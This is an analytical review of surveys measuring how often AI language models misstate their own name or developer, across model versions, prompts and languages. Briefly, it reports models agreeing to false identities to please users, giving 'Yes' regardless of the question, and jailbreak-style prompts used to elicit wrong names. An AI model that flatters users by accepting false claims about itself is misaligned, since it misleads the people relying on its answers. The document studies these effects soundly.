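| MiniMax-M2.5 | 82% | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 66% | 80% | 20% | 70% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61% | 30% | 0% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 57% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 37% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 34% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
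| Grok-4.1-fast | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Grok gave no wrong name in 120 conversations, while GPT-5.4 Nano and Llama 3.3 each gave a wrong name once. The wrong names were mostly those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as in other surveys.

Nobody systematically checked the judge against hand-labelled conversations, but Krishna and Jain looked over a subset and found that it was inconsistent between verdicts 1 (direct claims) and 2 (indirect claims). This makes the strict rates uncertain. The lenient rates count both verdicts, so a mix-up between the two doesn't change them.

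Running the models through OpenRouter adds another uncertainty. *Some models don’t identify with their official name* reports that hosts there add hidden system prompts to MiniMax and Seed models, and these prompts could have shifted those models' results in either direction.

### The falls between versions

Kimi's strict rate fell from 61% (73 of 120 conversations) in K2.5 to 11% (13 of 120) in K2.6. Qwen's fell from 74% in 3.5-Plus to 14% in 3.6-Plus. MiniMax's rate fell by about 20 percentage points between M2.5 and M2.7.

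The drops for Kimi and Qwen are too large and consistent to be noise. In both families the newer version did better on eleven of the twelve prompts and tied on the fictional one, where neither version made a direct claim. The judge's trouble telling direct claims from indirect ones can't explain the drops, since the lenient rates fell just as sharply, from 69% to 13% for Kimi and from 92% to 16% for Qwen.

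Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers improved the models' identity training, but say this needs checking. The errors that remained in Qwen3.6-Plus fit the suggestion. Sixteen of its 17 direct wrong claims came from the three prompts with images. If Alibaba's new training examples were all text, the training would probably work better for text prompts than for prompts with images. But some of the images contain clues that the model has to use in its answer, and these may have misled it.

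The improvement in Kimi doesn't seem to have lasted. K3, which is newer than K2.6, called itself Claude in 4 of 10 answers on July 17. The sample is small and the question was different, but the result is a reason not to infer a trend from two versions.

### Adaptive searches and comparable rates

Krishna and Jain also tried a cheaper version of their test on five models, with half as many conversations. It gives each prompt two conversations and then spends the rest mainly on whichever prompts have worked so far. If prompt *i* has succeeded in a share *rᵢ* of its conversations, the chance of choosing it next is:

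$$P(i)=\frac{e^{r_i/0.5}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/0.5}}$$

A prompt that always makes the model fail is therefore e², or about 7.4, times as likely to come up as one that never does. If a model always fails on one of the twelve prompts and never on the other eleven, the full test gives it a failure rate of 10/120, or 8%. The shorter test would give the same model two failures in the first 24 conversations and around 14 more in the remaining 36, for a rate of about 27%, more than three times as high.

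Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss this problem for "attack success rates", the share of jailbreak attempts that work. They say such rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They point out that a medical researcher wouldn't compare two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. A rate from single attempts and a rate from the best of many attempts differ in much the same way.

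Lee and colleagues' 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3 and STEMMA's 57% for DeepSeek-v3.2 don't show that DeepSeek's models have got worse, because the two studies used different prompts, judges, follow-ups and definitions of an error. Comparisons within STEMMA's main test are more reliable, since models of the same type received the same starting prompts. Comparisons within Lee and colleagues' study are less reliable than STEMMA's because the search adapted to each model. Even so, the gap between almost no errors for Claude and errors in a quarter of attempts for Qwen-Max is hard to explain by the search alone.

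### Does the pressure create the wrong names?

Models readily take on other names. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* describes a test in which one line in the system prompt identified the model as another developer's. In 29 of 38 combinations of model and name, the model accepted the false name in at least 90% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed that it was Kimi ten times out of ten. That line is a more forceful instruction than anything in STEMMA, but if it can change a model's stated name, a long and elaborate jailbreak might also do so.

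Lee and colleagues accept that this is a problem. They write that some of their templates contain strong guidance or role play, which may itself cause inconsistent answers. In one of their examples, Llama was playing a character when it replied that OpenAI had developed it as a project with sponsors in 2046, so the reply is weak evidence of who made the model.

Lee and colleagues' hard score addresses one version of the objection, that the prompt supplied the wrong name, by excluding every case in which the prompt contained an identity keyword. DeepSeek-V3's score then drops from 0.25 to 0.07. Lee and colleagues don't report how many prompts contained keywords, so we can't conclude from this drop that prompts containing a name caused 72% of the model's errors.

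Suppose there were 1,000 attempts and the hard score is a share of all of them. DeepSeek-V3 then made 250 strict errors, 70 of them on prompts without keywords. If 280 prompts had no keywords, the error rate was 25% both on those (70/280) and on the other 720 (180/720), so the keywords made no difference. If 500 prompts had no keywords, the rate was 14% without keywords and 36% with them, a large effect. The hard score is best read as a minimum, meaning that in at least 7% of attempts, DeepSeek-V3 brought up a rival's name that the prompt had not mentioned.

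STEMMA's distinction between direct and indirect claims is more useful for fictional prompts, which can lead a model to give a wrong name without containing one. Qwen3.5-Plus named a wrong maker in all ten conversations with the fictional prompt but never stated it as a fact about itself. A story about an AI's origins needs a company, and a famous one is the natural choice, so these answers are poor evidence of what the model would tell an ordinary user. The strict rate excludes them when the judge classifies them correctly.

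Lee and colleagues' hard score can count role play as an error, and STEMMA's strict rate ignores whether the prompt suggested a name. For example, Llama's reply about the year 2046 could count as an error in the hard score, but STEMMA's rules would put it only in the lenient rate. A study that applied both filters to the same answers would be considerably more convincing than either of these.

There is good evidence, though, that pressure isn't the whole explanation. Pressure alone would have made the instruct versions of Qwen2.5 fail too, but their strict scores were 0.001 or lower. Lee and colleagues also asked the models who had developed "PersonGPT", a made-up name typical of jailbreaks. Llama, Gemini and GPT invented an answer. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max and GLM-4-Plus did not, although they had the most identity errors, so a general tendency to make things up doesn't account for the ranking,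 though this evidence comes from only one question.

In some answers, Qwen-Max first declined to play the role that the prompt had assigned and then introduced itself as Claude, in wording that closely matched Claude's own refusals. It gave the wrong name after declining the role, so the name can't have come from the role.

Krishna and Jain chose indirect prompts on the assumption that models do adequately when asked directly. Their own results contradict this for several models, five of which gave a direct wrong name in 80 to 100% of conversations that began with the nearly plain question. That prompt isn't entirely neutral, because its system prompt about coding and its mention of a paid subscription might both suggest a well-known product, but it involves no fiction and names no rival. MiMo and Seed gave a direct wrong name every time on that prompt and never on the hypothetical and fictional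 prompts, so asking them indirectly produced fewer wrong names. Kimi K2.5 also calls itself Claude without pressure, as in its reply to "hi".

The results for Qwen3.5-Plus give the strongest reason to ask indirectly. It gave a wrong name in only one of ten conversations with the nearly plain question, so a conventional survey might well have missed the problem. When another prompt asked for a short poem and then for the truth about the model and its creator, with an instruction not to make anything up, it directly stated a wrong identity in all ten conversations.

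## The 2026 sweeps of 102 and 190 models

STEMMA's 16 models are enough to show that nearly plain questions can produce many wrong names, but too few to show how common the problem is. Two sweeps posted on LessWrong in 2026 covered more models in less depth. Each asked more than a hundred models short, ordinary questions, with no system prompt, no fictional framing and very little follow-up.

### The March sweep

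*Some models don't identify with their official name* describes its sweep as a quick survey. The author had Claude run it, and Claude was also one of the models tested. Each model received 32 different prompts through OpenRouter. The prompts included general questions such as "What is your name?", Chinese translations of these questions, bare greetings such as "hi", and one question containing the model's official name, such as "Are you Kimi K2.5?"

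According to the post, each model received 56 calls, with seven of the prompts sent four times each at a temperature of 0.7. But seven prompts sent four times and 25 sent once make only 53 calls, and it would take eight repeated prompts to reach 56. The total of 56 is probably right, because the post also gives about 5,700 calls for all 102 models. Of these, 99.2% succeeded.

The post also gives two slightly different counts of the models that named another model at least once. The count is 36 (35%) in the summary and 38 (37%) in the results section. The second is more likely to be correct, because the results section counts the other 64 models as free of such errors, and 38 and 64 add up to 102.

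Fifty-six answers are too few to reliably reveal a low error rate. If answers are independent, a model that gives a wrong name 1% of the time has a 57% chance of giving none in 56 answers (0.99⁵⁶). Some of the 64 models presumably do give wrong names occasionally.

The post lists the five highest rates. All five match a whole number of answers out of 56, so they are evidently shares of all answers. The last column of the table gives a rough 95% range for each rate.

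| Model | Maker | Wrong names | Answers out of 56 | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | DeepSeek | 77% | 43 | 64–86% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 39% | 22 | 28–52% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | StepFun | 27% | 15 | 17–40% |
| Mercury 2 | Inception | 23% | 13 | 14–36% |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 16% | 9 | 9–28% |

The ranges for the last three models overlap so much that their order means little, but Speciale's lead is too large to be due to chance. Kimi K2.5 and Step 3.5 Flash also had high rates in STEMMA, which used different questions and sorted answers differently, so their high rates are not specific to one survey.

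The rates probably understate how often a model gets its name wrong when it gives one. Most models answer "hello" with an offer of help and no name, and these answers count in the 56. The 56 also include answers to the question that contains the model's own name, which a model can get right by agreeing. If 16 of Kimi K2.5's answers had contained no name, its 22 wrong answers would be 55% of the remaining 40.

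### What a word search finds

The March sweep's word search covered written reasoning as well as answers, and excluded each model's own name and maker. There is a good argument for including the reasoning, because a wrong name there is an error whether or not the final answer repeats it. Speciale's reasoning, for example, contained "As ChatGPT, I should respond". The sweep also capped responses at 500 tokens, and a model that reasons at length can reach that limit before answering.

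But the post gives one combined rate for each model, not a separate rate for the answers alone. Someone who uses Speciale in an app that hides the reasoning might see wrong names in fewer than 77% of its answers.

Reasoning is also where a word search is most likely to go wrong, because models often mention other companies there without claiming to come from them. Kimi K3's reasoning contains reminders not to claim that OpenAI made it, and a simple search for "OpenAI" would count these as errors. K3 came out after the March sweep, but the search would have made the same mistake with any earlier model that reasoned similarly. A search for "ChatGPT" would also count a true statement such as "I'm an assistant similar to ChatGPT" as an error.

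The search may also have missed some errors, particularly in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. It matched names only where they had a word boundary on both sides. In Python, which many researchers use for such scripts, Chinese characters count as letters by default, so a search for "OpenAI" as a separate word would miss the name when Chinese characters touch it on both sides. Whether this affected the count depends on how the author wrote the search. In the two Chinese answers that the post quotes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which named ChatGPT and DeepSeek, spaces or brackets separate the names from the surrounding text.

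The clearest cases are still errors. Qwen3 Coder Flash, an Alibaba model, identified itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave its release date as April 2024. Both the name and the date are wrong, as Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

### Telling a model its real name

In the March sweep, some models that gave a wrong name were asked how they knew who they were, and then how they would respond if told that they were really the model on the label.

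The replies varied a lot. Qwen3.5 Plus, which had claimed to come from Google, corrected itself at once and said it was Qwen3.5, from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. Kimi K2 Thinking replied that persuasion could not change its identity. Kimi K2.5 doubted the correction in one run, while admitting that it had no firm proof of being Claude, and in another run accepted that it would have to take the correction seriously.

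Qwen's reply doesn't show that it recognized its own name, because the question contained that name and a model that agrees with whatever the user suggests would have given the same answer. A model trained on text about Qwen could also name the right laboratory without recognizing itself. To tell recognition from agreement, one would also have to offer Qwen a false name, such as Kimi, and see whether it accepted that one as quickly.

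The test in *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* that assigned models false names through the system prompt is close to this control. All six models other than Kimi accepted the assigned name every time. Models also changed their claimed knowledge cutoff to suit the name, so a model's ready acceptance of a name is poor evidence that the name is right.

Resistance to a false name also does not show that a model can identify itself correctly. Kimi K3 resisted the most in the test, calling itself Claude in only five of ten answers when the researchers told it that it was Claude. But it had called itself Claude almost as often without any instruction.

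A commenter on the March post suggested writing a wrong name into the model's own earlier reply and then asking the identity questions, to test whether one mistake leads to more in the same conversation. The sweep can't show this because most of its conversations were one question and one answer. The post warns that models behave very differently in long conversations.

### From 102 models to 190

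The March post promised follow-up work, and the 190-model sweep, online by August 2026, appears to be part of it. The two posts probably share an author, since they open with the same examples in nearly the same words. The new design fixed several weaknesses of the old one.

| | March sweep | Larger sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 102 | 190 |
| Questions | 32 prompts in English and Chinese | 8 questions, each in 8 languages |
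| Answers per model | 56 | 320 |
| How it sorted answers | Word search in answers and reasoning | Judge model |
| Models wrong at least once | 38 (37%) | About 60% |

The languages were English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. The temperature was again 0.7, and every model answered the same questions the same number of times, which makes the models' rates easier to compare.

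The August sweep collected more answers per model and covered a different mix of models and languages, so the rise from 37% to about 60% doesn't mean that models got worse between March and August. A model that errs 1% of the time had a 57% chance of passing the March sweep but would have only a 4% chance of getting through 320 answers without an error.

In the larger sweep, about 8% of all answers gave a wrong name, but the median model gave one in under 1% of its answers. More than half of the models made at least one error, so the median model gave between one and three wrong names in 320 answers.

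The worse half of the ranking gave about 99% of all the wrong names. All the models together gave about 60,800 answers, and 8% of these, or roughly 4,900, contained a wrong name. In the better half, about 76 models made no errors and the other 19 made at most three each, or at most 57 in total. The average error rate in the worse half was therefore about 16%. Perceptron Mk1 gave wrong names in 88% of its answers, which is about 280 answers, or one in seventeen of all the errors.

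The 8% figure also does not measure how likely an ordinary user is to get a wrong name. The sweep weights obscure and popular models equally, and it gives Vietnamese the same weight as English, which had the lowest error rate of the eight languages. It leaves out the system prompts that usually supply the name in commercial apps.

Neither post compares open-weight with closed models. Four of the five models with the highest rates in March are open-weight (all but Mercury 2), but that proves little unless we know how many of each kind were in the sample. Closed models made mistakes too, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, in the larger sweep, Claude Opus 4.8. A fair comparison would also have to separate the effect of openness from the effect of the maker. Many of the best-known open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies, so a high rate for the whole group might just reflect how those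 companies train their models.

### Who named whom

The wrong names that models gave in the larger sweep were usually ChatGPT or Claude. Models from the same family tended to make the same mistake. For example, Nvidia's Nemotron models called themselves Qwen or ChatGPT.

Large developers' models also misidentify themselves. Asked in Chinese what model it was, an OpenAI model named Anthropic as its developer. A Google model asked in Japanese identified itself as GPT-4o. Anthropic's models identified themselves as Qwen in one answer and DeepSeek-V3 in another, and models from Alibaba and DeepSeek both identified themselves as Google's Gemini. If each answer showed whose model the developer had copied, nearly every major company would have copied several others, which is hard to believe.

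Some of these answers are softer than others because of how the question is worded. One of the eight questions was "What should I call you?" An OpenAI model, asked this in French, suggested Google Assistant. A Google model replied that it had no personal name but was happy to answer to ChatGPT. A person with no name might also propose one if somebody asked what to call them, so this is weaker evidence than a flat statement that OpenAI made the model. (A Mistral model managed both at once in Japanese, answering that it had no name and was simply called Bing.)

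A judge model avoids the word search's trouble with denials but has smaller problems of its own. For example, a correct answer of "Tongyi Qianwen" will count as an error unless the comparison with official names treats it as the Chinese name for Qwen. The post doesn't report whether human readers checked the judge, though anyone can browse the answers. Mistakes by the judge would matter most for models near the median, where two or three wrong verdicts could account for the entire error rate, but they could hardly explain a rate of 88%.

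The latest Claude and OpenAI models do better on this point. When Variengien asked them in December 2026, without a system prompt, which model they thought they were, they identified with the right family (*LLMs don't know who they are*, 2026).

### Measuring consistency

The larger sweep measures consistency, the share of a model's wrong answers that give its most common wrong name. This distinguishes models that keep giving the same wrong name from those that give many different ones. Three Kimi models (K2, its September 2025 update K2-0905, and K2.5) named Claude in 95–100% of their wrong answers. At the low end, Perceptron Mk1's most common wrong name made up less than half of its roughly 280 wrong answers.

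Random guessing among famous assistants would not produce the Kimi pattern, so something in these models' training must associate them with Claude in particular. People usually suspect distillation from Claude. Perceptron Mk1 seems more to have learned to act as an AI assistant without learning which one it is.

The measure means little for a model with few errors, and about half of the models in the sweep made three or fewer. The post therefore plots consistency against the number of wrong answers, and the Kimi models stand out as high on both.

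Consistency also ignores the answers that a model gets right. Suppose one model calls itself Claude in all 320 answers, while another does so in 32 and gives its real name in the other 288. Both have a consistency of 100%. In the March sweep, Kimi K2.5 gave a wrong name in 22 of 56 answers, and either the right name or none in the other 34. The post suggests that consistency helps show whether a model holds a particular identity or lacks one, but K2.5 may be closer to having two identities.

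Another weakness is that the measure looks only at the top name. If a model divides 100 wrong answers equally between Qwen and ChatGPT, it scores 50%. So does a model that names ChatGPT 50 times and spreads the other 50 evenly over twelve more names, which is much closer to a jumble. Ecologists have a standard way to tell such cases apart when they measure the diversity of species. If *pᵢ* is the share of wrong answers that give name *i*, the effective number of names is:

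$$N=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

This gives 2 for the first model and about 3.7 for the second. The distinction would be most useful for families such as Nemotron, which have two common wrong names. A model that always gave one wrong name in Russian and another in Chinese would still count as scattered, so it would be better to calculate the measure separately for each language.

A model that uses Claude's name won't necessarily talk like Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* compared how often models used phrases typical of Claude, such as "I want to be direct with you", in scenarios that rewarded lying. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened honest answers this way in 88% of its responses. Kimi K3 did so in 11%, whether or not a prompt told it that it was Claude. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the phrases by hand and K3 is newer than the Kimi models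 in the sweep.

### "Are you Qwen?"

For the leading questions in the 190-model sweep, each model was asked whether it was ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, Grok, Kimi, Mistral or Doubao, leaving out its own family. Each question was sampled five times in English and five times in Chinese, so every model gave ten answers about each name.

Such questions are unreliable for models that agree with almost anything. We learn nothing about Claude when such a model agrees that it is Claude. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives an extreme example. Zhong trained 60 copies of a small Qwen model, letting each copy choose the reward, from 0 to 9, for its own answers to questions that were mostly about itself. Before this training, the model always identified itself correctly as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, the copies took on identities ranging from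 Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China, and many often answered "Yes" regardless of the question. Zhong had to filter out the worst of these before counting how many copies claimed to have feelings or to be conscious.

Agreeing to a wrong name can also be a form of politeness. *The Aria Test* quotes the written reasoning of Ernie 5.0, a Baidu model, after a user called it Aria. The reasoning includes the possibilities that the user might have confused it with another model or might want to give it a nickname. It also mentions the option of correcting the user, but Ernie went along with the name to keep the user comfortable. Some reasoning models in the same test resisted the name.

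This is why the sweep needed its invented names, Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt. No model can have learned from a rival's outputs that it is Meridian-4, so any yes to that name must come from a general readiness to agree. Researchers can subtract this baseline from the results for real names:

$$\text{excess}=\text{yes rate for a real name}-\text{yes rate for invented names}$$

Suppose two models each answer yes to "Are you Qwen?" in six of ten cases. The first also accepts the invented names in 18 of 30 cases, so its excess is 60% − 60% = 0, and it is no more likely to accept Qwen than an invented name. The second never accepts an invented name, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain its excess of 60 percentage points.

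The invented names are an imperfect baseline because they are unfamiliar as well as false. A model might reject Cobalt because it has never read about an assistant of that name, yet agree that it is any assistant it has read about. But almost no model in the sweep agreed that it was Mistral or Llama, although both are well-known families that appear in plenty of training text. So neither fame nor a general habit of saying yes can explain why models accept the other names more often.

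Qwen was the name that the widest range of models accepted, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The order was different for open questions, where ChatGPT and Claude were the most common wrong names. An open question shows which name comes up first, while a leading question can reveal a second or third candidate that the model would rarely offer unprompted.

Training against particular names might explain part of the difference. A model trained not to call itself ChatGPT would answer no to "Are you ChatGPT?" even if ChatGPT's answers had strongly influenced it, and it may not have been trained in the same way about Qwen. Also, half of the leading questions were in Chinese, which may favour Chinese names. Comparing the yes rates in the two languages would test the second explanation, but testing the first would require access to the developers' training data.

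## The ten-language survey and the effect of the question's language

The March sweep used English and Chinese, and the larger sweep used eight languages. A third survey covers only 48 models, but it tests each in ten languages and reports a separate result for each model in each language. These results show whether a poor average for Korean, for example, comes from many models doing slightly worse or from a few failing completely.

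ZenMux, which ran the survey, sells access to many makers' models, so it has no obvious reason to favour one of them. It told a commenter on Product Hunt's *ZenMux* page that it is a router, like OpenRouter, and charges by usage.

In November 2026, ZenMux's *Data Explorer* contained 50,700 answers. Of these, 84.5% gave the model's real maker and 8.2% gave another maker. The rest were abstentions, with 2.8% classed as "unknown" (answers such as "I'm an AI") and 4.6% as refusals. The survey marks answers by maker, so a model that gave the wrong product name but the right company would presumably be marked correct.

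ZenMux asked models from many vendors "Who are you?" in ten languages. It does not state how it worded the question in each language, whether it included a system prompt, or who or what sorted the answers. The list of wrong makers looks like a program's unedited output, since it has separate entries for Sber, Sber AI, SberAI and Sberbank, all names connected with one Russian bank.

The survey may also have used more than one wording or setting. It collected either 100 or 110 answers per language from each model. Two related models, Ling-2.6-1T and Ring-2.6-1T, each gave their maker's name in 40 or 41 of 110 answers in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. If every answer were an independent draw, these six counts would typically vary by about five in either direction. Their close agreement would make more sense if about four in eleven requests differed from the rest in some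 way, and only those requests got a name.

### Perfect scores and near-total failures

Sixteen of the 48 models named the right maker in every answer in all ten languages. They include Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7 Max. Another twelve were right at least 95% of the time.

At the low end, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave the right maker in 8.4% of its answers. LongCat 2.5 preview, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, did so in 9.8%, and hy3-preview, from Tencent, the owner of WeChat, in 32.2%. These three models produced about 2,285 of the survey's 4,150 wrong names, or 55%. Two of them are previews, so their makers may not have finished training them.

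DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named OpenAI in 77% of its answers and almost never named any other rival. It did far worse than its predecessor, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was right 96.6% of the time. LongCat named more than 40 makers, most often Anthropic (41% of all its answers), but also Ford, Zoom and several companies that probably don't exist.

The next table gives the percentage of answers that named the right maker for ten models that show the main patterns. It leaves out Spanish, German and Portuguese, but the last column covers all ten languages.

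| Model | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Russian | French | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hy3-preview | 59.1 | 98.2 | 64.5 | 19.1 | 5.5 | 45.5 | 0.9 | 32.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Code | 57.3 | 97.3 | 70.9 | 56.4 | 65.5 | 39.1 | 10.0 | 54.9 |
| LongCat 2.5 preview | 6.0 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.0 | 47.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 8.4 |
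| GLM-5.1 | 80.0 | 94.5 | 80.0 | 54.5 | 26.4 | 73.6 | 29.1 | 64.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 96.3 |
| Ling-2.6-1T | 37.3 | 37.3 | 36.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.5 | 18.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100.0 | 67.3 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.8 | 83.6 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.4 | 94.5 | 99.1 | 70.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 87.3 | 87.8 |

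ZenMux also lists a "top confusion" for each language, such as "OpenAI 28.7%" for English. These percentages match the share of answers from DeepSeek's three models that named OpenAI, out of 320 answers in each language. Converted back into counts on that assumption, the ten percentages add up to 801, exactly the total that ZenMux gives for DeepSeek models naming OpenAI. The English figure can't be a share of all English answers, because only 12.4% of those failed to give the right maker. The percentages therefore describe DeepSeek's models, and mostly V4.1 Flash, which gave 771 of the 801 answers.

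### Models that give no name

Ling-2.6-1T has a low score for a different reason from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Ling's maker is inclusionAI, the AI laboratory of the Chinese payments company Ant Group. The three inclusionAI models in the survey gave no usable identity in 70.2% of their answers and named a wrong maker about seven times in 3,200 answers.

Ring-2.6-1T never named a wrong maker, but it gave the right one in only 17.7% of its answers. The Data Explorer still marks it with a tick and the words "Always self-identifies correctly", which evidently mean that the model never named a rival.

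OpenAI's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. GPT-5.5 gave the right maker in 66.4% of its English answers and 100% of its Korean ones. None of OpenAI's six models named another maker in 6,300 answers, so the other 33.6% of GPT-5.5's English answers were all abstentions.

### Two models with opposite problems

Tencent's hy3-preview gave the right maker in 108 of 110 answers in simplified Chinese, but in only one of 110 in French. It rarely abstained, and across all ten languages it gave about 730 wrong names, including Anthropic 321 times, Microsoft 86, Google 72 and DeepSeek 61. It would have ranked among the better models in a survey conducted only in simplified Chinese and as the worst in one conducted only in French.

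Claude Opus 4.8 has almost the reverse pattern. It was right every time in English and five other languages, but in only 74 of 110 answers in simplified Chinese. ZenMux doesn't break down wrong names by language, but its totals give a range. Opus 4.8 failed 49 times, naming DeepSeek in 29 answers, OpenAI in two and nobody in 18. Only 13 of the failures were outside simplified Chinese, so at least 18 of the 31 wrong names were in simplified Chinese. Its rate of wrong names there was therefore between 16% and 28%, and the remaining failures there were abstentions. In the 190-model sweep, Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese.

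Simplified and traditional Chinese are largely the same language written in different characters. Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional characters. Opus 4.8 was right in 99.1% of answers in traditional Chinese, 32 percentage points more than in simplified. hy3-preview did worse in traditional Chinese, with 64.5% of answers right compared with 98.2% in simplified. Each model did poorly in only one of the scripts, so a survey that used a single script would have missed the difference.

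### The surveys disagree about the worst language

In ZenMux's data, models answered correctly most often in simplified Chinese, at 90.7%, and least often in Korean, at 80.7%. English came third, at 87.6%. In the 190-model sweep, models did best in English and worst in Japanese.

The surveys disagree partly because they count different things. The 190-model sweep ranked languages by wrong names, while ZenMux ranks them by right ones, so abstentions lower a language's position only in ZenMux's ranking. In ZenMux's chart of answer types, wrong names make up about 12% of answers in French, the highest share of any language, and 10% in Korean. In simplified Chinese, wrong names can't exceed about 5%. Even when ZenMux's languages are ranked by wrong names, English doesn't come first and Japanese doesn't come last, so the different measures don't fully explain the disagreement.

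The surveys' results even differ for individual models. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that in the March sweep, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave wrong names only when asked in Chinese. In ZenMux's survey, it answered correctly all 220 times in the two Chinese scripts but failed in French, Russian and German. The March sweep couldn't have found those failures because it didn't use those languages. The lack of Chinese errors in ZenMux's survey is harder to explain. The March sweep used several wordings of the question, and perhaps ZenMux's wording doesn't trigger the error, or the service may have changed between the surveys.

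Qwen models are no more consistent. Several erred only in Chinese in the March sweep, but in the 190-model sweep the Qwen2.5 models had high error rates in Korean, Russian and Spanish and made no errors in Chinese. The instruct versions of Qwen2.5 almost never claimed to be ChatGPT or Claude under Lee and colleagues' jailbreak search, so a model that gives its correct name under a jailbreak can evidently still get it wrong in Korean.

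### How the mix of models changes the average

Of ZenMux's 48 models, 28 come from Chinese makers. Averaging the two groups separately, with every model counted equally, gives very different pictures:

| Language | 28 models from Chinese makers | 20 other models | All 48, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 87.9% | 94.5% | 90.7% |
| Traditional Chinese | 82.3% | 97.3% | 88.6% |
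| English | 81.0% | 96.8% | 87.6% |
| Japanese | 72.3% | 95.7% | 82.1% |
| French | 70.4% | 96.8% | 81.3% |
| Korean | 69.3% | 96.6% | 80.7% |

Of the ten languages, the models from Chinese makers do best in Simplified Chinese. The other 20 models do worst in it, though it is only just behind Russian, at 94.9%. Korean is the worst language overall, but only because of the Chinese makers' models. The other 20 do about as well in Korean as in English.

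The order of the pooled averages therefore depends on which models a survey includes. Models from Chinese makers do 6.9 percentage points better in simplified Chinese than in English, and the others do 2.3 points worse. If *p* is the share of models from Chinese makers, the lead of simplified Chinese over English is:

$$\text{lead}=6.9p-2.3(1-p)$$

In ZenMux's sample, *p* is 28/48, or 58%, which gives a lead of 3.1 points. The lead disappears when *p* falls to 25%, and below that English comes first, even if no model changes its behaviour. A different mix could therefore put English ahead in the 190-model sweep, although that sweep also used other questions and many older models.

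Four models account for most of the advantage of simplified Chinese over English among models from Chinese makers. LongCat, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Doubao Seed 2.0 Code and hy3-preview each score about 40 to 50 points higher in simplified Chinese. The average advantage is 6.9 points with them and 0.9 points for the remaining 24 models, so asking in English does not make a typical Chinese model misstate its name. Of the 20 models from other makers, 14 have identical scores in the two languages. The small average difference in this group comes mainly from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which do much worse in simplified Chinese, and GPT-5.5, which does much better.

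Models from Chinese makers score on average 11.7 points lower in Korean than in English, and the three inclusionAI models account for over 40% of that gap. Those three rarely name a rival, so much of what looks like confusion in Korean is a failure to give any name.

These figures are also relevant to Li and colleagues' choice to question Chinese models in English and American models in Chinese. On average, ZenMux's models do make more errors when questioned this way. But French or Korean would have been a harder test than English for the Chinese models.

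### Name lessons in only a few languages

One explanation for the language effects is that developers teach a model its name with few examples, mostly in one or two languages. Tülu, for instance, was taught its name with 24 conversations. The model may not fully apply what it learned when it is asked in other languages.

The inclusionAI models are the best evidence for this. Ling-2.6-1T and Ring-2.6-1T named their maker in over a third of their answers in English and Chinese, but in none of their answers in Japanese, Korean, Russian or Spanish. They didn't name a rival instead, so a more famous assistant's name can't have displaced the right one. They seem to have no name to give in those languages.

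GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also fits this pattern. It identified itself correctly in 94.5% of answers in simplified Chinese but only 26.4% in Korean. About 275 of its 285 wrong names were Google. If the wrong names came from text in each language, they would probably vary more across the ten languages. It seems more likely that GLM-5.1 has one fallback identity, which it gives wherever its official one is weak.

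Results from newer models suggest that developers can fix the problem. The two GLM-5.3 models in the survey were right in at least 96% of answers in every language. Claude Opus 5.5 was right every time in simplified Chinese, where Opus 4.8 had failed in a third of its answers. Better training on the models' own names would explain both improvements, though the developers may have changed other things too.

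This explanation can't easily account for why Opus 4.8 failed in simplified Chinese in the first place. Anthropic would have had to teach the model its name less well in simplified Chinese than in traditional Chinese, Korean or Portuguese, which seems unlikely.

### Different assistants in different languages' text

The other explanation is that a question in a given language may lead a model to name the assistant most prominent in that language's pretraining text. Mainland Chinese websites presumably discuss DeepSeek more than Claude, and French websites give Mistral, a French company, more attention than Korean ones do.

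The language of a question also affects models' answers about other facts. *Same question, different history* (2026) asked models who deserves credit for inventions that several countries claim. They were far more likely to mention the Russian radio pioneer Alexander Popov when asked in Russian, and they mentioned Bi Sheng, the Chinese inventor of movable type, when asked in Chinese. The language made little or no difference for magnetic resonance imaging, which was included as a control because everyone with a claim to it is associated with English. The paper suggests that the models may simply be reflecting the training text in each language.

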